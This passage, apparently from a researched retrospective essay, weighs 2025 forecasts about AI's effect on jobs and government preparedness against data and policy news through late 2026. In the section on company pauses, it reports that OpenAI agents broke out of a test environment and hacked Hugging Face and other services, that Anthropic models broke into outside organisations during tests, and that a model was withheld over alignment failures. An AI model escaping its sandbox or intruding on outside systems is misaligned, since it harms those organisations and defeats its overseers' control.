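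VandeHei and Allen also wrote in their own voice that companies would replace people as soon as AI could work as effectively, perhaps in six months or in several years, and that this could eliminate tens of millions of jobs very quickly. In September they reported in Axios' *Jobs crisis in plain sight* (2025) that all 20 chief executives they had spoken to the week before were scaling back hiring plans. In an October edition of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) they pointed to Amazon, which was cutting 14,000 white-collar jobs and had cited AI.

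Kevin Roose published his column on 30 May, and The Star reprinted it as *For some recent graduates in the US, the AI job apocalypse may already be here* (2025). Unemployment among recent graduates had reached an unusually high 5.8%, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had warned that their situation had "deteriorated noticeably". The research firm Oxford Economics had found this unemployment concentrated in technical fields such as computer science, where AI had improved fastest. One technology executive told Roose that his company no longer hired software engineers below mid-level.

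Roose wrote that such anecdotes did not add up to mass joblessness, that most economists saw several causes, and that Amodei's timeline could be "wildly off". But he was convinced that the economic data showed "only the tip of the iceberg".

| Who | Date | Forecast | Time given | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klein | 4 March 2025 | AI that writes most code affects the labour market | None | Partly borne out |
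| Amodei, in Axios | 28 May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs disappear | By May 2030 | Not yet due |
| Amodei, in Axios | 28 May 2025 | Unemployment reaches 10–20% | May 2026 to May 2030 | Not yet due |
| VandeHei and Allen | 28 May 2025 | Tens of millions of jobs could go very quickly | None | Not checkable |
| Roose | 30 May 2025 | Graduates' troubles are "only the tip of the iceberg" | None | Partly borne out |

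### The national figures

US unemployment was 4% in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). It had stayed between 4.1% and 4.3% from March to October, according to The Tribune's *US nonfarm payrolls rise by 165,000 in October* (2026). About 7.1 million people were unemployed in October. That number would have to rise by roughly ten million for the rate to reach the low end of Amodei's range.

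The low rate makes the job market look stronger than it was. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, although economists had expected them to add 90,000. The Labor Department lowered its earlier counts for September and October by 78,000 jobs, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

Unemployment can stay low despite weak hiring if fewer people are looking for work. The Straits Times' *US likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November* (2026) attributes the smaller supply of workers to Donald Trump's immigration crackdown and the retirement of baby boomers. Some economists it quotes think the country may need almost no new jobs each month to keep the unemployment rate steady. So AI could slow hiring substantially without sharply raising unemployment.

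AI was also creating jobs, though not the kind Amodei feared it would eliminate. Factories added 101,000 jobs and construction firms 95,000 between January and October 2026, after both had cut jobs in 2025. The Straits Times attributes the growth partly to the boom in building data centres.

The investment bank Goldman Sachs had expected AI to raise unemployment by only about half a percentage point while workers adjusted, according to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*. At the end of 2026, the national unemployment rate looked much more like Goldman's forecast than Amodei's, although Amodei's forecast had more than three years left to run.

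Some of the evidence against a jobs crisis comes from his own company. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that AI had not materially raised US unemployment. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*, reports that McCrory compared workers whose jobs include many tasks that people use Claude to automate with workers in less exposed jobs, and found that unemployment had not risen faster in the first group. McCrory did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher by July 2027.

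McCrory's comparison could easily miss the graduates Roose wrote about. Unemployment statistics usually classify people by their last job, so graduates who have never had a job have no occupation in the data. McCrory did acknowledge that hiring of young workers in roles highly exposed to AI had softened.

Amodei's account changed several times. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". By May he was suggesting that if AI automated 90% of a job, people would do the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026) described this change of tone in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. In June Amodei argued that lasting job losses might be inherent in the technology. The May 2025 version is the one to judge, because his numbers and dates come from that interview.

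### Recent graduates

In June 2026, unemployment was 5.7% among recent graduates and 4.1% among all workers, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). Roose's figure for recent graduates a year earlier was 5.8%, so by this measure there was no further sign of AI taking jobs.

Graduates were still worse off than three years earlier. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, put their unemployment rate at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points over that period. All of that rise had apparently happened by the time Roose wrote. The rate also counts graduates who settled for jobs that don't need a degree as employed, so graduates' prospects could have worsened without changing it.

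### The Stanford payroll study

Better evidence for Roose's view appeared three months after his column, when three Stanford economists published a study of records from the payroll company ADP. The latest update, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), tracks between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at a fixed set of firms each month from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five ranked groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up.

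Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%.

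Many articles quote a gap of 13% from the study's first version. The researchers calculated that figure differently from the 19% for June 2026, by adjusting for changes that affected whole firms, so comparing the two makes the gap seem to have grown faster than it did. By the method used for the 19% figure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025.

The gap came from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them, which fits the account of the executive who told Roose he had stopped recruiting junior engineers. It would also fit if managers were hiring less because they *expected* AI to do the work soon. Roose had worried about this, because companies that expect entry-level jobs to disappear soon have less reason to train anyone for them.

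But since 2022, hiring has also slowed in jobs with little exposure to AI. The executives who told VandeHei and Allen they were hiring less may have been sincere in citing AI, but AI is unlikely to explain the whole slowdown.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do. Young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people used Claude to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where people used it more as an assistant. The researchers suggest that AI can most easily replace knowledge from textbooks, which is most of what new graduates have to offer, while experienced workers also have what they learned on the job.

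This is a reason to think AI matters but does not prove that AI caused the decline. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that they could not yet say definitively what the cause was. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

Roose is partly right, since the gap for young people in exposed jobs kept widening after he wrote. But he also said that industries were "rapidly phasing out" graduates' jobs in favour of AI, and a fall of 11% in three and a half years is much slower than that.

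### Why the national rate barely moved

A simplified workforce of 1,000 people shows why a 19% gap might not show up in the national unemployment rate. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the Stanford sample, so the example includes 100 of them. In November 2022, 57% of this age group worked in the more exposed jobs. The other numbers are calculated from the study's growth rates and rounded.

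| Group | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, more exposed jobs | 57 | 51 |
| Aged 22–25, less exposed jobs | 43 | 47 |
| Everyone else | 900 | 962 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,060 |

Young workers lost six jobs in occupations more exposed to AI and gained four in less exposed ones. Everyone else gained 62 jobs.

If the exposed jobs had grown by 10% like the others, they would have employed 63 young people instead of 51. If all 12 missing workers were unemployed, the unemployment rate would be only about one percentage point higher. In practice, some of them would have found other work or stayed in education, so the effect would be smaller.

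By the same arithmetic, the two parts of Amodei's forecast do not fit together very well. If half of the 57 exposed jobs vanished and nobody who lost one found other work, unemployment would rise from 4% to about 7%. The actual rise would be larger, because some people in entry-level jobs are older than 25. But for unemployment to reach 10%, let alone 20%, AI would probably have to put many experienced workers out of work too.

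AI can have large effects on small groups of workers even when total employment shows little change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and total employment. It also cites research on an online freelance platform where, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24%. These results bear out part of Klein's prediction, since AI has affected some people's work, but nobody has shown that AI coding tools have had the broader effect he seemed to have in mind.

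### Is remote work to blame?

The main rival explanation for young workers' troubles is that companies are less willing to hire beginners when people work from home. New employees need a lot of supervision, and they learn partly by sitting near more experienced colleagues. If remote work makes both harder, a company has a reason to hire someone who already knows the job.

This is hard to tell apart from an effect of AI because the same occupations are exposed to both. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top for each, and electricians and janitors near the bottom. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean they were identical.

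Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they looked at AI exposure alone, it seemed to explain much of the fall in the junior share of new hires. Remote work alone seemed to explain about as much. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from zero.

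They also compared companies that had offered remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 with companies that had a similar mix of occupations. The companies that offered remote work went on to hire relatively fewer junior people. This test is more convincing than the first because it depends on what companies did rather than on what their employees could in theory do from home.

Other research also suggests that remote work plays a large role. Lambert and Schindler cite an estimate that it accounts for 64% of the increase in young graduates' unemployment since 2019. According to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026), Temple economist Joshua Mask found that new workers in occupations suited to remote work were earning less than others, but found no consistent harm in those exposed to AI.

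The timing also suggests that AI wasn't the original cause. David Deming, a Harvard economist, told OPB that junior hiring had begun to decline about six months before ChatGPT came out. Only 3.7% of American firms reported using AI in September 2023, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*, and graduates had been losing ground to other workers for years before that. EPI's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen over the past three years for young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in AI-exposed jobs.

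Brynjolfsson and colleagues answered the remote-work argument by adding Lambert and Schindler's own work-from-home data to their analysis. The table shows the fall in employment, in percentage points, for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth.

| Adjusted for | Firms tracked since 2018 | Firms tracked since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 19.3 |
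| Remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Education | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| Remote work, education and interest rates | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Adjusting for remote work changes the gap surprisingly little. Adjusting for education changes it much more, and none of the resulting estimates is precise enough to rule out no gap at all. Something other than AI may have hurt jobs that usually require a degree. Or AI may be hurting those jobs in particular, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. They found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which somewhat supports AI as the cause.

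The two studies measure different things, which may be why they disagree. Lambert and Schindler looked at who got hired, and their data end in 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted everyone employed in one country up to June 2026. The gap was still widening then, years after offices had emptied, and AI agents had become much better at programming by then. Lambert and Schindler don't claim to have ruled out large effects from AI.

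Both explanations could be right. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, Deming argues that the pandemic split junior office jobs into separate, routine tasks in a form machines could read. On this account, remote work started the decline and made it easier for AI to continue it.

### Trillions of dollars

Roose's forecast of trillions of dollars in "economic value" has until March 2035 to come true, and so far the easiest part to measure is what customers pay. Anthropic and OpenAI together had annualised revenue of more than $105 billion in mid-2026, according to figures from Reuters and the Business Times. At that rate, they would take in about $900 billion by the deadline. To reach $2 trillion, they would need to average a little more than twice that rate.

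So the prediction looks quite achievable if "value" means revenue, but revenue is a poor measure of what AI is worth to its users. A programmer who pays $200 a month for an AI tool may get thousands of dollars' worth of work from it, while a company may pay for one that its staff hardly use.

Spending on data centres is even less informative, because construction adds to national output and employs builders whether or not the data centres ever earn back their cost. The Straits Times reports that data-centre construction reached a record annual pace of $105.2 billion in October 2026, nearly double the pace of a year earlier.

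### Hanania's question

In November 2026 the political commentator Richard Hanania argued that people often confuse forecasts of AI's progress with forecasts of its effects on the world. He thought those who said AI would improve very quickly had clearly been right, but those who said it would transform the world had not. He asked, "Where is the growth? The job loss?" and found the lack of transformation more puzzling as AI became more capable.

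Tyler Cowen declared that AGI had arrived but still expected little upheaval to follow, and the employment figures support that expectation. In about a year, AI systems went from struggling with drop-down menus to operating ordinary office software, while national unemployment hardly changed. His prediction about upheaval held up better than those of most of the columnists.

But some of the predictions of transformation, including Amodei's and Roose's, still have years left. There is also good reason to expect a delay. Transformer points out that electricity took decades to change the economy because businesses first had to redesign their buildings and the way they worked. When Hanania wrote, coding agents had been good enough to impress many programmers for only about a year.

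This reply supports the view that AI will eventually transform the economy. It gives much less support to Amodei's forecast, which requires companies to replace workers far faster than they adopted electricity. If adoption takes decades, his forecast for 2030 will be wrong even if the changes he predicts eventually happen.

Economists also disagree about whether earlier technologies are a good guide to AI's effect on jobs. Those technologies destroyed some jobs, and people moved into new ones that machines couldn't do. Anton Korinek, an economist who spoke to Transformer, thinks sufficiently intelligent machines would learn the new jobs faster than people could, leaving workers with nothing to switch to. So far the data fit both views, because both allow for an early period when companies hire fewer beginners and most people keep their jobs.

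An earlier editorial, Hindustan Times' *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse*, accepts that AI has not yet destroyed many jobs but argues that governments cannot wait. As an example, it says about two million Americans may have lost their jobs to Chinese competition between 1999 and 2011. US employers lay off at least that many people in a typical month, yet the losses helped to elect Trump and led to the highest tariffs since the 1930s. White-collar workers have more political influence than factory workers did, so AI might cause a political upheaval well before it much affects the unemployment rate.

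## Were governments and companies unprepared?

In March 2025 Kevin Roose wrote that no level of government had a realistic plan for AI's risks or benefits. Ezra Klein thought people in government expected AGI but had not worked out what to do about it, particularly about jobs. Roose also thought that leading AI companies were unlikely to "pump the brakes voluntarily".

### Did the companies slow down?

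In the column that the Oman Observer reprinted, Roose answered technology leaders who feared that early worries about AGI would lead to excessive regulation. He pointed out that the Trump administration wanted AI to develop faster, and that companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the next models. With that much money at stake, he did not expect the companies to slow down by choice.

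In early 2026 he looked right. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling more capable models, had committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

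Then in July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). At the end of the month, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had also broken into three outside organisations during tests. Both companies then stopped some of their work. The table draws on their own announcements and on The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

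| Company | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August 2026 |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, after another agent gained limited internet access | From late September to 1 October 2026 |

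No government had ordered these pauses, so Roose was wrong on a literal reading. The pauses were also expensive. In August OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company has reasons to play up its sacrifices, but in late September OpenAI also gave up the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, attributes that decision to alignment failures, meaning the model did not reliably behave as its developers intended.

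Roose's defenders could reply that the pauses were partial and short, and that the companies stopped only because something had gone wrong. The first two points are correct. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that smaller-scale training and evaluations would continue. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and released Astra six days later. The Press Trust of India dated the September incident to the 20th, so that pause lasted at most 11 days. A day after withdrawing GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

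A two-week pause would hardly show up in measures of AI progress. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so two weeks of progress is about 0.6 points, roughly as much as a model's score can change between editions of the index.

The objection about incidents is only partly convincing. An airline that grounds its planes after a crash without being forced to has still made a choice. But we can infer little from that choice about whether it would cancel flights as a precaution, which is closer to what Roose doubted AI companies would do. The best evidence against him is OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra over problems found in internal tests, before any customer had used it.

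Roose's forecast was therefore partly right. Some companies slowed down despite the money, but so far none has done so for long.

The companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to start again. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety evaluator, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out when a model is too dangerous to handle normally, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). So within a year, both companies had changed or begun to change their rules for when to stop.

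### What did the government know?

Klein called his episode *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, but his guest, Ben Buchanan, had already left government and was describing what the Biden White House had believed.

On jobs, the transcript supports Klein's complaint. He told Buchanan that labour economists "do not know what to do about AI" and asked whether the White House had held meetings about it. Buchanan said officials had talked to economists in 2023 and 2024, but that this was more of an intellectual exercise than a policy exercise, because any serious response would have needed Congress, which was not going to act. Klein replied that policies begin as intellectual exercises and that he wanted at least "some ideas on the shelf" in case the disruption was severe.

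Buchanan did not claim to have a plan for workers who lose their jobs to AI. He shared Klein's doubts about retraining, and he disliked the idea of a universal basic income because he thought people need something meaningful to do each day. This is good evidence for Klein's view that the government was unprepared, since Buchanan had good reason to make his record sound better.

He had a better answer on AGI in general. In the edited interview that Klein's newspaper published, he argued that someone can see a technology coming without a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. The Biden administration had restricted exports of advanced chips to China and set up an AI Safety Institute, which relied on companies' voluntary cooperation. He thought these steps would buy time and give the next administration something to build on.

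Donald Trump's administration had only just taken office, and Buchanan said its officials had given themselves six months to work out an AI policy, so in March 2025 the federal government did not have even a written plan. Roose's claim holds for the United States. It is less fair to the European Union, which had already passed its AI Act, although much of the detail was still unsettled.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who used to work for Klein, titled his reply to the episode *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, by contrast, argued that under both Biden and Trump the government had acted as "chief enabler" of American companies racing to build AGI. On this view, Washington did have a plan to win the race, and talk of AGI's arrival gave it an excuse to neglect the harm AI was already doing.

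Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, defends slow governments, even though he thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years. He told Wiblin that in a democracy the government is "sort of meant to be reactive", because the public is supposed to want something first. His argument works well for problems that build up gradually, when people have time to notice them and vote, but less well if Klein is right that AI will disrupt work much faster than railways or electricity did.

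Roose had also written that nobody had a plan to capture AI's benefits. Klein gave the example of drug trials, because AI might propose new drugs much faster than the existing system could test them. The government's use of AI was also at an early stage. When Klein asked why the White House had not had Anthropic's Claude draft some options on jobs, Buchanan said officials had first had to sort out the government's use of AI. By autumn 2026 the government had an official chatbot, America.gov. Officials talked about letting people use it to apply for passports, but Mowshowitz reported that this was still only a demonstration.

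### Laws, and who may write them

Governments have done more since then. In August 2026 the EU gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots run on. But it had just postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

In the United States, the states have moved first, with Illinois, New York and California passing AI laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

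The White House has mostly tried to stop such laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the administration wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by more than two to one.

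Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. The administration has also tried to override state AI laws generally, through an executive order, a proposed framework for Congress and a draft statement from the Federal Trade Commission. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of these is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that only Congress could override the state laws.

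In September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on AI safety at the White House. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and critics quoted in Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* called it "as dangerous as it is absurd". It did have some practical use because, as Mowshowitz notes, it gave the companies permission to meet and agree on safety standards. Buchanan had told Klein that the new administration would have to decide whether voluntary safety measures should become mandatory, and eighteen months later it had chosen another voluntary agreement.

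Roose could not fairly write today that governments have done nothing about the risks, but passing an AI law does not necessarily mean having a plan for AGI. The California law requires companies to describe their own precautions and report what goes wrong. A plan for AGI would also specify who tests a system that might be AGI, who can stop its release, and what happens if it starts replacing workers in large numbers.

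Companion bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar come closest. Landes (2026) reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that they would pause work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations until a federal review process was running, and would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. The threshold is a tenth of the one in Fiefia's bill, so it would cover many more models. Both bills are still in committee.

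### After the midterms

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

AI had become a major political issue while unemployment was still about 4%, but jobs don't seem to have been the main reason. Voters also approved dozens of local restrictions on data centres, and Landes reports that people were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

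Roose discussed the results with his podcast co-host Casey Newton in NPR's *What the midterms could change about AI Policy*. Newton said this was "not pacing the frontier", referring to Dario Amodei's September call for the industry to coordinate the speed of AI development. Much of the computing capacity planned for 2027 already exists, so AI companies may not feel the restrictions until 2028, and they could build abroad instead. Newton also recalled that Democrats had controlled Congress and the presidency for part of the 2010s without passing any meaningful technology regulation.

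Roose worried that building fewer data centres could hurt the economy and delay improvements to the electricity grid, which were on his own 2025 list of preparations. But he had long wanted more people to have a say in AI, and he thought the votes were what "democratic buy-in" looks like, even if many people voted no.

Congress has not settled much on AI. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a group on AI safety, which plans to help write bills and investigate AI malfunctions. But some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI because they wanted to keep the subject in their own committees.

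In early December the United States still had no federal law that amounted to a plan for AGI. A draft bill by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is the main House bill on advanced AI. By November Trahan was reworking it to let stricter state laws stand and to require companies to disclose how they use AI to build better AI. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trump could veto any bill that passed.

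### Is there a plan for job losses?

Klein asked for policy ideas that would be ready when needed, and there are now quite a few. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), from the think tank Equitable Growth, is one set. Senators have introduced others.

Ron Wyden's bill would let people claim unemployment benefits for 52 weeks, instead of the current maximum of 26, when the unemployment rate reaches 8.5%. It would also cover more kinds of workers and set national minimum standards (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). The longer benefits would help a great deal if Amodei's forecast of 10–20% unemployment came true, but they wouldn't help young people who can't find work in AI-exposed jobs while the national rate stays near 4%.

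Senator Mark Kelly's bill would tax large technology companies to pay for benefits and training. In a collection of endorsements from his office, Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, praised it for helping both people starting out and people who lose their jobs mid-career. That makes it a better fit for the problem the payroll data show. But Klein's question to Buchanan, "Are all these people going to become nurses?", still needs an answer, because the bill relies partly on retraining.

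The third bill, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Mark Warner, would make companies report more fully on AI-related layoffs. Warner thinks that AI may create new kinds of work in the long run, but that nobody has good data for the period before then. By late October, when Wyden introduced his bill, the Hawley–Warner bill and similar proposals had stalled, and most Republicans were following Trump's hands-off approach, according to World Journal's *擔心AI讓大批勞工丟工作 民主黨參議員提案擴大失業保險*, which relays a New York Times report.

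Klein was right that the government had not settled what to do about work, and it still had not by December 2026. Passing the Hawley–Warner bill would give officials better information, but perhaps not the information they most need. The gap in the Stanford payroll study came from reduced hiring, which a count of layoffs would miss.

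## Which columnists changed their minds?

In May 2026 Ezra Klein wrote about jobs again, arguing that AI probably would not cause mass unemployment. Kevin Roose left The New York Times that summer and published a book on the race to build AGI, which he still considered momentous. Dylan Matthews, a former Vox journalist who had dismissed worries about AI in 2015, admitted his error most plainly.

### Klein's argument about jobs

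Klein (2026) published *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won’t happen* in the Times on 3 May 2026, and New Savanna's *Perhaps AI won’t suck up all the jobs* (2026) quoted it the same day. Klein began with the reasons people were afraid. In a March poll, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, thought AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Klein could see why people believed this, because companies have an obvious motive to buy a machine that cheaply does what their staff do on a computer.

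But the economic data did not match the warnings. Unemployment was 4.3% in March 2026, average hourly earnings were stable, and demand for software engineers was booming even though coding agents had become very good. Klein suspected that some technology companies were reversing an earlier hiring binge and blaming AI because investors liked that explanation. He pointed out that unemployment had been 4.4% in March 2020. That comparison makes the 2026 rate look favorable because the pandemic had already begun to push unemployment up that month.

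Klein then turned to Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, who argues that we can predict an economy's future by asking what will be scarce in it. Food was scarce for most of history, then manufactured goods, then technical knowledge, which is why doctors and programmers earn so much. If AI makes knowledge cheap, Imas thinks human contact will be scarce. As people get richer, they spend more on services in which the person providing them matters, such as a tutor who knows their children. Klein gave the example of baristas, who are more numerous than ever even though machines have made espresso easy to make at home.

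Klein did not say whether these jobs would pay as well as the ones lost to AI. A lawyer who became a barista would not count as unemployed, even though she would earn far less.

Many people might not have to change jobs. When VisiCalc, the first electronic spreadsheet, came out in 1979, some people predicted mass unemployment among bookkeepers, but the number of accountants quadrupled over the next 40 years. Eldar Maksymov, an accounting professor at Arizona State University, gave this as an example of the Jevons paradox. In 1865, the British economist William Stanley Jevons wrote about steam engines that got more than twice as much power from the same amount of coal. Britain's coal use tripled because cheaper power greatly increased demand.

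The paradox depends on how much extra work people want. If AI lets one accountant do the work of four, accounting firms will need fewer accountants unless clients want at least four times as much accounting. Klein's statistic also switches from bookkeepers, whose jobs seemed to be in danger, to accountants, who prospered. Spreadsheets could have helped accountants and still put many bookkeepers out of work. Maksymov also offered broader evidence, writing that employment grew faster in the major occupational groups that adopted computers heavily than in those that did not.

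Klein based his last argument on his own experience. Over the previous year, AI had often given him better help than the best person he could reach at that moment, a test Ethan Mollick had suggested to him. He had expected to need people less as a result, but AI gave him more to talk to them about. He saw his doctor after it flagged his symptoms as concerning, and the doctor diagnosed allergies. He also brought new topics from AI to his editor and his therapist.

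This is weak evidence about the job market, because Klein can afford to book another doctor's appointment every time an AI gives him a good answer. Someone with less money might be glad to skip the doctor.

He had also become warier of AI as a research tool. In March 2025 he thought a Deep Research report was at least as good as the median work his teams had produced. In 2026 he wrote that reading one difficult book slowly was far better than absorbing summaries of 12. The people he knew who used many AI agents felt more productive, but he had not noticed their work improving, and in some cases it had clearly got worse.

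### Eight million or eighty million

Klein thought AI was more likely to take some jobs than to cause mass unemployment, though he did not rule out the latter. He called the loss of some jobs "the possibility we're least prepared for", and thought that if AI displaced 8 million workers, it might be harder to handle than if it displaced 80 million.

Klein reasoned that the size of a disaster affects whom people blame. The COVID shock was so large that nobody could blame workers for losing their jobs, and the government supported incomes on an unprecedented scale. Workers in towns devastated by Chinese competition, by contrast, got very little help. Klein thought Congress might act if everyone with a marketing degree lost their job, but that if unemployment among marketers merely tripled, politicians would offer them a few months of benefits and some retraining that did not work.

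Eighty million people are nearly half of the American labour force, and eight million are about 5%. If eight million people lost their jobs at once and found no new ones, unemployment would rise from about 4% to about 9%, close to the bottom of Dario Amodei's range. Congress would probably find that hard to ignore. Klein's argument works better if the losses come slowly. Eight million losses over ten years would be about 67,000 a month, and roughly five million Americans already leave or lose a job every month.

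Governments may also be less generous toward people replaced by AI than they were toward workers during COVID. In 2020 governments had themselves ordered many businesses to close, and they expected the emergency to end. Neither would be true of permanent automation, so even 80 million displaced workers might get less help than Klein supposed.

Klein also worried about Imas's prediction that jobs will come to depend on relating well to other people, because the young are getting less practice at it. They spent about 12 hours a week with friends in 2003 and about five in 2024. The share of high school seniors who had been on a date fell from 80% in 2000 to 46% in 2024. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, so AI cannot have started the decline, but Klein feared that artificial friends and partners would make it worse.

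### Did Klein take anything back?

Klein did not retract his 2025 forecasts in this essay. He had said he could not see how automated coding would fail to affect the labour market, and an economy in which AI takes some jobs is consistent with that. He narrowed the forecast by adding that he did not expect full automation or mass unemployment. He gave no deadline, so this prediction cannot be confirmed, although mass unemployment in any year would show that he was wrong.

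The essay is harder to reconcile with his forecast of AGI, which he did not mention in it. Spreadsheets did only part of an accountant's work, so when clients wanted more analysis, accounting firms had to hire people to do the rest. An AGI of the kind he expected could do the rest too, so demand for accounting might grow tenfold without creating any jobs for accountants.

Imas's argument would still hold after AGI arrived, because it depends on customers wanting a human being. Klein also acknowledged that AI might replace people where earlier tools had helped them. But someone who expects AGI by March 2028 and thinks mass unemployment unlikely needs to explain why. Klein did not say whether he expected companies to adopt AGI slowly, expected jobs that depend on human contact to grow very fast, or had become less sure of his date.

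Klein had become more sceptical of the people who gave him that date. He now suggested that AI leaders might understand neural networks better than labour markets, or might have "bought too deeply into their own marketing materials". Gary Marcus had told him something similar the day after Klein's 2025 episode, but about the technology rather than jobs.

### Roose after GPT-5

Hard Fork, Roose's podcast with Casey Newton, covered GPT-5 on 8 August 2025, the day after its release. According to the description of the episode, *GPT-5 Arrives, and We Try the New Alexa+* (2025), Sam Altman called the model a major upgrade but also said "we're not at A.G.I. yet". So OpenAI, the company most likely to make the AGI claim Roose had forecast, was not yet making it.

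Five weeks later, when many people had decided AI was stalling, Roose and Newton interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants governments to stop AI development long before anyone reaches superintelligence. The reading list for Hard Fork's *Are We Past Peak iPhone?* also included "AI as Normal Technology, revisited", whose title suggests a much calmer view. Roose evidently still thought very powerful AI was worth discussing, but his choice of guest is much weaker evidence of his views than his own reply to Marcus or Cal Newport would be.

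Roush (2026) reported on 18 June that Roose would leave the New York Times in August (*Tech columnist Roose departing NY Times*). In *Leaving The Times*, Roose explained that he and Newton wanted to build and own a company that "takes AI progress seriously" and is clear-eyed about both the capabilities and the risks. He described no quarrel with the Times over AI and called it the best news organisation in America.

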